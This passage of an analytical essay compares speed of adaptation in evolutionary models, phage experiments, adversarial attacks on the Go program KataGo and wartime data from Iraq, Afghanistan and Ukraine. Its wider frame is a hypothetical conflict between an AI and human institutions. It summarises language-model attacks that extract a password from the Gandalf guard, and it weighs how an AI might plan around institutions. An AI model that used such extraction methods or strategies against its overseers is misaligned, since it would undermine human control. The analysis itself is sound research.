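Here r is the number of host mutations for each parasite mutation, N is the size of each population and w is the strength of selection. Many of the simulations use an N of 50 and a w of 0.05, which makes φ about 10.9. If both populations mutate equally often, the hosts win half the time. If the hosts mutate ten times as often, they win 84% of the time, and if they mutate a hundred times as often, 91%. No further increase can take them above 92%, because a population that mutates faster also produces more harmful mutations, and in a small population some of these spread by chance. With populations of 100, the ceiling rises above 99%, but hosts that mutate ten times as often still win only 90% of the time.

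Of these models, this one most clearly supports the claim that the faster adapter wins a conflict. That support depends on the two sides having strictly opposed interests and on the losing side being able only to wait for the right mutation. The advantage can also take time to appear, since a higher mutation rate alone had made no difference to the outcome after 50 generations.

### The Red King: when slower evolution pays

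When two species need each other, the one that evolves more slowly can gain more from the relationship. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed this in *The Red King Effect*, using a model of mutualism, in which each species provides something the other needs. Ants, for example, protect certain caterpillars and get food in return.

Each species in the model can be generous or selfish. In Veller and colleagues' payoffs, when a selfish partner meets a generous one, the selfish partner gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two selfish partners get nothing, and two generous partners get k each, where k is less than 2. Both arrangements with one selfish and one generous species are stable, but each species gets more in the one where it is selfish.

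The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that the arrangement the two species reach depends on where they start. If most members of both species are selfish, either species would gain by becoming generous. The faster one changes first, which leaves the slower one with no reason to change, so the slower one keeps the larger share. If most members of both are generous, the faster species becomes selfish first and takes the larger share.

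If one species evolves far faster than the other and every starting mixture is equally likely, how often the slower species gets its preferred arrangement depends on k. When k is 1.5, selfishness stops being an advantage once more than a third of the partners are selfish, and the slower species gets its preferred arrangement two-thirds of the time. When k is 0.5, selfishness remains an advantage until 60% of the partners are selfish, and that figure falls to 40%.

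In a book chapter, also called *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation. If one side cannot give way, the other must either yield or get nothing.

Veller and colleagues found that the effect depends on why a species is faster and on how long the two species have been evolving together. The table shows which species does better in their model. "Small" means that k is below a value slightly under 1, and "large" means that k is above it.

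| Reason that one species is faster | Conflict, short run | Conflict, long run | Mutualism, small k, short run | Mutualism, small k, long run | Mutualism, large k, short run | Mutualism, large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Faster | Faster | Faster | Neither | Slower | Neither |
| More mutations | Neither | Faster | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
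| Larger population | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

The long-run results for mutualism differ because mutations occasionally move a pair from one stable arrangement to the other. If k is small, the pair usually switches after the generous species has turned selfish, at a loss to itself. Strong selection makes such a harmful change very unlikely to spread, so a species under strong selection tends to get stuck in the generous role. More mutations or shorter generations don't help, because a species that enters the arrangement that benefits it more often also leaves it more often. In large populations under strong selection, a switch may take so long that the first arrangement is effectively permanent.

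Other details can reverse the result. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) modelled a species that evolved at an eighth of its partner's rate. The slower species got the smaller share until the model added a large enough reward for cooperation, and then it got the larger share.

The Red King effect has little bearing on a war in which each side wants to destroy the other. The slower species gains because its partner does better with a small share than without the partnership. A parasite has no such reason to give way to a host that cannot change, and will exploit it. But many conflicts also involve bargaining over something both sides want to keep, such as trade or a ceasefire. A legislature that cannot revise its terms for a year might get better terms from an AI that can revise its own in a second, if the AI needs the agreement.

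### Steering a predictable learner

A fast learner can be easy to exploit. A rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever would have beaten her opponent's last move will lose every round after the first to an opponent who knows this. If he opens with rock, she plays paper next, so he plays scissors. She then plays rock, and he plays paper. He has to change his move every round, but he learns nothing during the game.

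Computer scientists have studied such contests with more sensible learners. They call the player who plans around the learner's method the optimizer. The learner typically uses a "no-regret" method, so over a long game she does about as well on average as she would have with the best single move. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) compared the optimizer's winnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what he would get if he committed to a strategy first and a rational opponent then chose her best reply.

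Deng and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, the optimizer can always get at least the Stackelberg value. He can get more from some learners who have more than two moves and favour whichever move has done best on average so far. He can get no more than that value from a learner with no "swap regret", meaning that she could not have done noticeably better by replacing one of her moves with another every time she used it. The learning method can therefore matter as much as its speed.

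The optimizer's extra winnings can be large. The 2024 paper *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* describes repeated auctions in which the seller can collect nearly all the value that the sales create when the buyer uses a common learning algorithm. But a buyer and a seller both gain from trade, so their relationship is not like a war.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player, the learner, keeps a running total of how well each move would have done and shifts towards the moves with the highest totals. The step size, η, determines how strongly she shifts. The other player, the optimizer, knows both the game and her method. If η is small, she takes a long time to abandon bad moves, and the optimizer can gain an amount proportional to 1/η just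 by playing a safe strategy. If η is large, he can alternate between strategies so that she keeps switching back and forth. In most games, this "alternating trap" gains him an amount proportional to ηT over T rounds.

Suppose the game lasts T = 10,000 rounds, and ignore constants that vary from game to game. A slow learner with η = 0.001 can lose 1,000 points through slowness and 10 through the trap. For a fast learner with η = 0.1, these losses are reversed. With η = 0.01, each loss can be 100. The learner does best at this middle speed, which is 1/√T. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception. An optimizer who randomises evenly earns nothing from a slow learner, because all the learner's moves do equally well against him, but the optimizer can still trap a fast learner.

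This makes fast adaptation a weakness, though a limited one. At the middle speed the learner loses about 0.01 points a round, and this average loss shrinks as the game gets longer. An AI that can learn quickly could also choose to learn more cautiously.

The optimizer also needs to know a lot about the learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that an optimizer who does not know the learner's payoffs, and knows only that her method is no-regret, cannot reliably steer her to the Stackelberg outcome. Even if he knows her algorithm fully, the best strategy can be too hard to compute (*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, 2025). Facing several learners can also hurt the optimizer. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which he gets less than the Stackelberg value.

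In a conflict between an AI and an institution, either could be the optimizer. Many institutions publish their rules and change them only after evidence has built up, so an AI could plan around them. People could do the same to an AI if they understood how it learned and could act often enough to mislead it.

### Whether speed ends the cycle

In the rock-paper-scissors example with a delay, the slow player goes from paper to rock to scissors and back to paper. If he switches every ten rounds, a full cycle takes 30 rounds, whether the fast player answers after one round or five. Her speed determines who wins most of the rounds, but it doesn't stop the cycle or change its length. The hosts and parasites in Veller and colleagues' model also keep cycling, however unequal their mutation rates, because the losing side eventually produces the mutant it needs.

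Speed can end the contest in FlipIt, but only if pressing has a cost. The slower player quits because each press costs more than it brings in. If pressing were free, the slower player would have no reason to stop, even if it were in control only 0.5% of the time.

A faster parasite can also stabilize a coevolutionary cycle without defeating the host. *Speed of adaptation and genomic footprints of host-parasite coevolution* (Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan, 2013) models hosts that may be resistant and parasites that may be able to overcome resistance. If the parasite has one generation for every host generation, no mixture of the types is stable. If it has two, the populations can settle into a stable mixture of all types, but only when resistance and the ability to overcome it both carry fitness penalties. In the simulations, chance destroyed the mixture in small populations. It lasted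 only in populations of 10,000, and only for some sizes of penalty.

In these models, the players choose from a few strategies fixed in advance. *On the Baldwin Effect under Coevolution* (Bull, 2020) simulated two species with far more options, where the value of each gene depended partly on the other species' genes. When a species had 20 genes, and so about a million possible forms, its partner's speed of evolution made no notable difference. When it had 100 genes, and so about 10^30 possible forms, a faster partner generally reduced its fitness more, as long as each gene depended on more than one of the partner's. Speed may therefore matter more when there is more left to discover. However, the partner's changes helped or harmed the species at random, whereas an enemy would look for changes that do harm. The possible forms were also still fixed in advance, since neither species could evolve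 a new kind of gene.

All these models let a losing side play on at full strength, but a defeat in war can cost an army its soldiers or a country its government. Suppose that a rock-paper-scissors player who loses five rounds in a row is out of the game, and that the slow player still switches every ten rounds. If the fast player takes four rounds to answer each switch, she averages only 0.2 points a round, but she never loses more than four in a row, and the slow player is out before he can switch again. If she needs five rounds, she is out first. Under this rule, a small difference in speed decides the contest. The claim that a faster AI would defeat human institutions similarly depends on the institutions being unable to recover from what they lost while they were behind.

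## Experiments in which two sides adapt to each other

In these experiments, unlike in mathematical models, each side has to develop its own responses to the other, but researchers can still set or measure how fast each side adapts. The sides are bacteria and viruses, programs that play the board game Go, and small simulated fighting forces.

### Bacteria and phages in flasks

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria by attaching to a molecule on the cell's surface and using the cell to make copies of themselves. A bacterium becomes resistant if a mutation changes or removes that molecule. A mutation in the phage can then let it attach to the changed surface and infect the bacterium again.

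Paterson, Vogwill and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, compared phages facing an adapting opponent with phages facing a fixed one. They started twelve flasks, each with ten million identical bacteria and ten thousand identical phages, and moved the contents to fresh broth every two days for 24 days. For six flasks, they transferred 1% of both the bacteria and the phages, so both could keep evolving. For the other six, they killed the bacteria with chloroform, kept only the phages, and added ten million bacteria of the original type.

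The phages that faced adapting bacteria changed about twice as much as the others, ending up 22.7 from their ancestor on Paterson and colleagues' measure of genetic distance, against 11.1. Most of the extra changes were in genes for the parts of the phage that attach to bacteria. Phages that had evolved against the fixed bacteria could not infect any of the bacteria that had adapted. *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* reports a similar experiment with another phage, which evolved 3.4 times faster when its host was evolving too.

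In the flasks, unlike in the mathematical models, how fast a phage adapted depended partly on its opponent, so a side that adapts quickly may make its opponent adapt faster too. It may also push its opponent towards a new ability. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* examined six types of phage that were partway to being able to enter cells through a different surface molecule. Four of the six had a larger advantage over their ancestor on bacteria that had adapted than on the original bacteria.

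However, the phages that changed faster were not more numerous. Paterson and colleagues counted about 25 million phages per millilitre in the flasks with adapting bacteria and 32 million in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The price of a high mutation rate

Some bacteria, called mutators, mutate much more often because they have lost part of their machinery for correcting copying errors. *Coevolution with viruses drives the evolution of bacterial mutation rates* (Pal, Maciá and colleagues, 2007) found that mutators can arise when bacteria evolve alongside phages, the viruses that infect them. Within 200 bacterial generations, a quarter of the populations that shared a flask with phages had evolved mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher than before, while none of the populations without phages had. The mutator populations were also more likely to drive their phages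 extinct.

These mutators arose by themselves, so something else about their flasks might have hurt the phages. *Impact of bacterial mutation rate on coevolutionary dynamics between bacteria and phages* (2010) describes a better-controlled test that put mutators in some flasks and otherwise identical normal bacteria in others, all with the same phages. The mutators quickly became more resistant to the phages in their own flasks, and the phages could not keep up. But by the end of the experiment, the normal bacteria were about as resistant. The early lead from a higher mutation rate can still decide the contest if the phages die out while it lasts.

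A high mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations, as it did in the mathematical model of hosts and parasites. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* reports that bacteria with many harmful mutations lost fitness faster during a contest with phages and were less resistant to them. O'Brien, Rodrigues and Buckling pointed out in 2013 that mutators also produce more "social cheats", bacteria that live off substances their neighbours make and contribute none themselves.

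Adapting to an enemy can use up capacity that would otherwise go into growth. In *Osmotic conditions shape fitness gains and resistance mechanisms*, bacteria and phages both became fitter when they evolved independently. When they evolved together, they gained less fitness and sometimes became less fit. Several genes that often mutated in bacteria evolving alone never mutated in bacteria evolving with phages.

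### How the flask contests end

Many early contests between phages and the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles, according to the review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. In a full cycle, the bacteria become resistant and the phages then overcome the resistance. Each contest ended when the bacteria evolved a form of resistance that the phages never overcame. The biologists Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that the bacteria had more options, because many different mutations can alter a surface molecule but few allow a phage to attach to the altered version. Mutating faster would have helped a phage overcome resistance sooner, but only if there was a mutation that could overcome it.

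*Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the species in Paterson and colleagues' flasks, can keep the contest going much longer. In an experiment described by Brockhurst and colleagues, the bacteria's resistance and the phages' ability to infect both rose for a long time and then stopped rising. After that, different types of bacteria and phage kept replacing one another without either side improving overall. Resistance had become a growing burden on the bacteria, which made it harder for them to increase it further. In nutrient-poor soil, where resistance is a heavier burden from the start, this turnover began without the long rise beforehand.

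The variety of threats also matters. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, exposed the same bacteria to one of two closely related phages or to both at once. The bacteria kept raising their resistance as the phage improved when they faced only one, but not when they faced both. This difference did not require either phage to mutate faster.

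### KataGo and the programs trained to beat it

In the Go experiments, researchers recorded how much computing each new attack required, in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

The encircling trick that beat the Go program KataGo was the second that Wang and colleagues found. Their first attacker, which took only 20 GPU-days to train, got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule, and the new attacker learned the encircling trick.

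The table lists the main rounds reported by Wang et al. and Tseng et al. KataGo is harder to beat when it examines more positions before each move, so win rates at different search depths are not directly comparable. A zero in the third column means the attacker did no new training.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Attacker's new training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move |
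|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Early-pass trick | 20 | 99.9% | None |
| June 2022, with passing rule | Early-pass trick | 0 | 0% | None |
| June 2022 | Encircling trick | 2,223 | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Encircling trick | 0 | 0% | 32 |
| May 2023 | Encircling trick, retrained | 1,155 | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Encircling trick, retrained again | 1,098 | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 1,697 | 91% | 512 |
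| May 2024 | Encircling trick from the December 2023 round | 0 | 3% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Two-stone trick | 0 | 0% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Encircling trick, retrained from the May 2023 attacker | 293 | 75% | 4,096 |

In the two-stone trick, a new kind of attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the attacker used the exchange to revive a dead group. KataGo's training nearly stopped each known attack, until the researchers retrained the attacker.

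The last retraining took far less computing than the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues think the previous attacker learned slowly because of its long training schedule and because it happened to settle on a narrow version of the trick, so the drop in computing does not show that KataGo was getting easier to beat.

Between June 2022 and May 2024, KataGo's estimated training total rose from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days. The attackers used much less, but KataGo's total overstates the compute spent on defence. Most of its training went into playing ordinary Go better, and never more than a few tenths of a percent of its practice games started from positions based on the attacks.

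In games that KataGo lost to the encircling trick, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate fell only one move before the attacker captured KataGo's stones.

### Nine rounds with both sides under control

Tseng and colleagues also ran a contest in which they trained both sides, starting with the June 2022 version of KataGo as the defender and the encircling attacker as its opponent. First they trained the defender against the attacker until the defender's win rate levelled off. Then they held the defender fixed and trained the attacker until it won most of its games or reached its computing limit. They ran this cycle nine times.

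The defender needed between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round and the attacker between 238 and 1,195. In total, the defender used 282 and the attacker 5,114, about 18 times as much. Part of the gap was due to the researchers' choices. For instance, they estimated that they had wasted 420 GPU-days in the fourth round on an unnecessary stage of the attacker's training. Without that stage, the attacker would still have used nearly 17 times as much. The defender had the easier job because it could practise against a finished attack, while the attacker had to discover a new one.

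The defender quickly learned to beat each version of the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games when it examined 256 positions per move. It would have looked like the winner if the experiment had stopped one turn earlier, but the attacker had the last turn. The attacker's final version, which no defender trained against, won 59% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move and 42% when it examined 65,536.

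By a rough calculation, if each side had one processor and started work as soon as the other finished, nine rounds would have taken about 5,400 days. The defender adapted faster in this contest and would have spent only 282 of those days catching up, so an unanswered attack would have existed about 5% of the time. This assumes that the defender could study each attack as soon as it was ready. An attacker who kept a new trick secret until an important game could still win that game.

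The nine rounds gave the defender some protection against attacks it had never encountered. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against the final defender, without letting them learn from the earlier attackers. The new attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it examined 4,096.

Adapting too hard can harm a Go program, as it can the mutator bacteria. In preliminary trials, Tseng and colleagues varied how much of the training data came from games against the attacker. When the share was 20% or more, the program often became much weaker at ordinary Go. They settled on about 10%, which let the program learn the defence quickly without losing strength.

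### Narrow and broad answers

The encircling attacks all look like versions of one trick to a human player. Tseng and colleagues say that anyone who knows how to beat one could almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo had to learn a separate answer to each version, so the attacker could make a small change and start winning again. A defender that understood the trick in general would not have needed to adapt quickly, because new versions would not have worked against it.

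Changing the network's design did not produce a general defence. KataGo's network processes the board mainly through small neighbouring areas, and its developer suggested that this might cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker still beat the program in 78% of games, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a network combining the two designs did better than an ordinary one against the existing attacker. But the attacker had not been retrained against the combined network, and the KataGo rounds showed that success against an old attack may give little protection against a new one.

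The attack was simple enough for people to learn. The expert who used it to beat Leela Zero had studied the attacker's games, and he also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have since used the attack. Finding it took more than 2,000 GPU-days, but people who had done none of the training could then use it. Online players also helped the defence by finding new encircling positions that KataGo's developer could add to its practice games.

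### Simulated contests with one side's learning switched off

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) simulated a fight on a ten-lane board. An attacker sends units down the lanes and chooses each unit's health, speed, range and other traits within an energy budget. Four defenders at the far end can move sideways, shoot, heal and use special abilities. The attacker wins if a unit gets across or a defender dies, so longer games are better for the defenders. Hill trained the two sides together for 500 games, then repeated the training with one side choosing its actions at random. The table gives averages over 100 runs. "Flanking" means sending units down opposite sides of the board at once, and "spreading" means that the defenders move apart to cover several lanes.

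| Which side learned | Average length of game (steps) | Games with flanking | Games with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19 | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| Both | 83 | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| Defenders only | 216 | – | 13.2% |
| Attacker only | 14 | 13.7% | – |

Each side did better when its opponent could not learn, but it developed fewer tactics. Hill concludes that the tactics came from the two sides adapting to each other. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the opponent that could not learn acted at random, so it was incompetent as well as fixed. A skilled opponent that had stopped learning might also have forced the other side to develop tactics. KataGo was such an opponent, and the programs that trained against fixed copies of it discovered elaborate tricks.

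In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), only the attackers adapted. Language models wrote programs to extract a password from Gandalf, a game in which another language model guards the password with different defences at each level. Three versions of the method each built up a collection of attacks that together beat the first six levels, but single attacks were less versatile. Attacks that disguised the request but let the password appear in the reply had trouble at levels 3 and 4, which checked the reply for the password. The same attacks worked at levels 5 and 6, where openly asking for the password in coded form failed. This variety of defences slowed the attackers down, and combining two successful attacks into one was hard because the combination could break either of them.

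### Being faster and moving last

In the flasks, both sides adapt at the same time, so the population that adapts faster will usually have responded most recently to the other's changes. The mutators benefited from this for a while. The Go researchers held one side fixed while the other trained, so the slower side could take as long as it needed and still respond last. Their results show that retraining can defeat a fixed defence, but not that an attacker would stay ahead of a defender that was also retraining. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing a defender that updates itself while attackers are still looking for a weakness.

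The Go contest had not settled when the researchers ran out of computing power. Hill's 500 training games are also too few to show whether that contest would settle. Only the flask experiments show contests ending or reaching a lasting pattern, and those outcomes depended heavily on which mutations were possible and how burdensome they were.

All these experiments made trial and error easy. With ten million bacteria in a flask, evolution can test a huge number of mutations at once, and the population survives even if nearly all of them fail. Wang and colleagues' attackers played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position. An army cannot rehearse against an exact copy of the enemy. In a conflict between an AI and human institutions, humans with a copy of the AI could have an advantage, because they could test it as often as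 they liked. The AI could not copy a legislature, so it would have to rely on a simulation.

Go also lets both players see the whole board, and the defender in the nine-round contest could play as many practice games as it needed against each new attacker. A real defender may see only the damage, or may not notice the attack at all.

Losses in Go do not carry over, as in most of the mathematical models, whereas a phage population that dies out is permanently gone from its flask. In the nine-round contest, the defender trained for an average of 31 GPU-days per round while the attacker waited. A bank or an army would have to keep operating while it developed a response, and might keep taking losses.

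## War records: roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones in Ukraine

Researchers can't hold one army fixed while the other trains, as the Go researchers did with their programs, so they have to study wars through recorded dates and counts. For Iraq and Afghanistan, they have a dated list of coalition deaths in each province. For Ukraine, they have counts of the drones Russia launched and of those Ukraine shot down.

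### Intervals between fatal days

In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) asked how insurgents in Afghanistan killed coalition soldiers more and more often, although the coalition was far stronger. Their data came from iCasualties, a public database, and covered Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, both to the summer of 2010. For each province, they listed the "fatal days", on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and measured the intervals between them. They excluded attacks that killed no soldiers because those happened almost every day.

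They then fitted a progress curve, a formula that industrial researchers use to describe how workers speed up with practice:

τₙ = τ₁n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first interval in days, τₙ is the nth interval, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. The intervals stay the same if b is zero and grow if b is negative.

The values of b differed widely between provinces, but they followed a pattern. The longer the first interval, the faster the later ones shrank:

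b = 0.91 log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25

This line accounts for about 90% of the variation in b between the Afghan provinces. Suppose the first two fatal days in a province are 100 days apart. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the line gives a b of 0.57. The tenth interval is then 100 × 10^(−0.57), or about 27 days.

Johnson and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out one province, fitting the line to the others, and predicting the missing province's fatal days from its first interval alone. The predictions for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah came close to the real dates, even several years ahead. Even the worst prediction had the right order of magnitude. The real intervals tended to become longer than predicted, which the researchers took as a sign that the coalition was getting better at disrupting attacks.

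The regularity is less mysterious than it looks, as a few more worked cases show.

| First interval | b | Tenth interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.09 | 24 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 27 days |
| 300 days | 1.00 | 30 days |

The first intervals differ by a factor of ten, but the tenth are nearly the same. All curves that obey the formula pass through a single point, at about the thirteenth interval, where the gap is 24 days. The formula therefore describes provinces that started at very different rates and arrived at a similar one. A province that had a long lull after its first death will have a high b, whether or not its insurgents learned quickly. However, chance alone would not explain why the intervals mostly shrank, since a steady rate of attacks would produce growing intervals about as often as shrinking ones.

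### A lead that changes by the toss of a coin

Johnson and colleagues adapted the Red Queen hypothesis from biology to explain the curve. In their version, the Red Queen is the insurgency, and her opponent, the "Blue King", is a larger, slower army that cannot immediately match each of the insurgency's advances. It therefore edges ahead from time to time instead of staying in the same place.

Her lead, R, goes up or down by one after each fatal day. The real causes are too complicated to follow, so in the model a coin toss determines each change. After n tosses, R is typically about √n from its starting point, which is 5 after 25 tosses and 10 after 100. The researchers assume that the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, so the intervals between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n. This gives a b of 0.5, roughly in the middle of the values they observed.

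If the army never adapts, the lead grows by one at every step and b is 1. If the army quickly cancels each advance, the lead and b both stay near zero. If the army makes advances of its own, the lead becomes negative and the province becomes peaceful.

About half of all coin-toss walks stay mostly below zero. Johnson and colleagues use this to explain why about half the provinces, including 9 of the 18 in Iraq, had too few fatal days to fit a curve. But a province where few coalition soldiers served would also have few coalition deaths, and the study did not rule out this explanation by comparing deaths with the number of soldiers in each province.

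The coin in the basic model is also fair, so neither side adapts faster than the other, and the insurgents lead in some provinces by luck. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the lead comes from luck or clever tactics. A good fit to a b of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the insurgents adapted faster. That idea came from earlier writing on insurgency and evolution, and the data on fatal days cannot test it because they do not include when either side introduced a new method.

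### The surge, and a campaign with only one side attacking

In Iraq, the intervals stopped shrinking and began to grow around the time of the American troop surge of 2007. Johnson and colleagues fitted the formula only to the period before this turn. When they restarted the count at the turning point, b was generally negative. They point out that more soldiers did not mean more deaths, so the number of targets cannot fully explain the curve. By the turning point, the coalition had more troops, and many Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans were working with them. Either change could have lengthened the intervals without the army learning any faster.

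Neil Johnson later helped apply the same curve to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the targets had no air defences (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson 2018, *Quantitative patterns in drone wars*). The strikes became rapidly more frequent and then rapidly less frequent, which means b went from strongly positive to strongly negative. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to constraints on the American side, such as political opposition, and note that it fits with the closure of a main drone base in 2011. The targets did adapt somewhat, using vehicles less after strikes on vehicles peaked. But if b can change this much for reasons internal to the attacker, a high b in an Afghan province need not mean that the insurgents were out-adapting the coalition.

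### The effort to defeat roadside bombs

Roadside bombs killed many of the soldiers in these records. When the coalition jammed the radio signals that set off the bombs, insurgents switched to wires and pressure plates, which work without radio. The coalition also brought in heavily armoured vehicles that could survive many blasts. According to Johnson and colleagues, these vehicles were slow and had to keep to certain routes in both Iraq and Afghanistan. The researchers suggest that insurgents in different provinces could copy one another's tactics partly because their opponent behaved the same way everywhere.

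The coalition had plenty of money for new ideas. In 2006 the US Defense Department set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization to counter improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs). The organisation, which also funded Johnson and colleagues' study, had received more than $18 billion by 2011, according to the US Government Accountability Office. In 2012 that office counted 1,340 potentially separate projects against such bombs across the department, and found that the department had no easy way to list them all. Without such a list, units could miss solutions that already existed, and the department could pay for the same one twice.

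A count of deaths cannot show how long each countermeasure worked. If jammers stopped half the radio bombs while insurgents planted twice as many of another kind, the intervals between fatal days might not change. The count also cannot show how many soldiers would have died without the jammers.

### Jamming and fibre-optic cable in Ukraine

The operator of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio, so the other side can stop it by jamming the signal. One answer is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the signals. Russian units were the first to use such drones widely, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes another answer, the TFL-1, which, if the radio link fails, can continue by itself towards a target that a person has chosen.

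Nets can stop drones that are controlled through a cable and so cannot be jammed. Ukrainian forces have put up nets to catch drones that approach important supply roads. They also increasingly resupply their troops at night, in bad weather or under trees, where Russian drones have the most trouble spotting them.

Jamming remained useful despite these countermeasures. Burke (2026), in *August in Ukraine*, an account of briefings in Kyiv and Lviv, lists enemy jamming, darkness and poor weather among the things that still limit small drones. A jammer keeps part of its value as long as the enemy has some radio-controlled drones, unlike a move in rock-paper-scissors, which becomes worthless as soon as the opponent switches to its counter. An army that switched off all its jammers would soon face more radio-controlled drones.

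### Interceptors and jet-powered drones

Russia attacks Ukraine's cities with Geran drones, its versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed. The older models have propellers. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones for much less than the price of a missile.

Ukrainian forces tried interceptors in combat in 2025, but *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) dates their large-scale use to spring 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and then its attacks declined noticeably.

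Russia responded by fitting drones with jet engines. It launched about 300 jet-powered drones in June, 1,500 in July, and about 800 in four days at the end of August, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026). Ukraine had shot down 95–98% of propeller-driven Shaheds the previous winter, but on 31 August it shot down only 79% of all drones. Russia also sent the jets in small groups, roughly every half hour, which kept Kyiv under air-raid alert for 15 hours of one August day.

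Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that the jet-powered drones might leave a mobile team of gunners as little as six seconds to fire, compared with about a minute before. This puts the drone inside the gunners' decision cycle, in Boyd's sense, but only because it flies fast. Its flight speed does not measure how quickly Russia or Ukraine could change its methods.

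By 30 August, Ukraine had four possible interceptors for Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones* (2026). The first successes in combat followed in September, when President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was stopping about 55% of the drones. By 6 December the figure was 80%, according to the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026).

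The rate did not rise as smoothly as these two figures suggest. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that on 30 September Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jets in twelve hours, two days after Zelensky had put the average in large attacks at 57%. The figures for October also differ. Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (2026) gives the General Staff's figure for that model alone. Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026) reports that a third of all jets evaded interception, which implies a rate of about 67%. Some counts include drones that Ukraine jammed, and some cover only one model. Most also come from a government at war, which has reasons to reassure its citizens and to ask its allies for more weapons. The improvement since September is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

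Even by stopping 80% of the jet drones, Ukraine had not cancelled the advantage they gave Russia. Drapatyi said that his forces could stop 95–100% of propeller-driven Shaheds, depending on the weather. A jet was therefore still at least four times as likely to get through, about five months after Russia began launching jets in large numbers. Ukraine's earlier innovation, the interceptor, also still worked against the older drones, which Russia kept launching.

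### Inventing an answer and producing it

Oleksiy Honcharuk, who advised the first commander of Ukraine's drone force, thinks speed of adaptation is the decisive factor in this war. In *Winning Time*, Honcharuk (2026) proposes judging every decision by the time it gains, meaning the interval between a new weapon's arrival at the front and the enemy's first working countermeasure. He contrasts a unit that updates its methods every six weeks, or about nine times a year, with one that updates them once a year. He offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements of the two armies.

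By this measure, the jets gave Russia an advantage of roughly three months, from June to the first Ukrainian successes with new interceptors in September. But a first working countermeasure protects very few people. At the start of September, an unnamed Ukrainian official said the country had drones that could shoot down the newest Gerans, but only a few hundred of the thousands it needed. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reports manufacturers' estimates that it could take up to six months to build enough of the new interceptors and train pilots to fly them.

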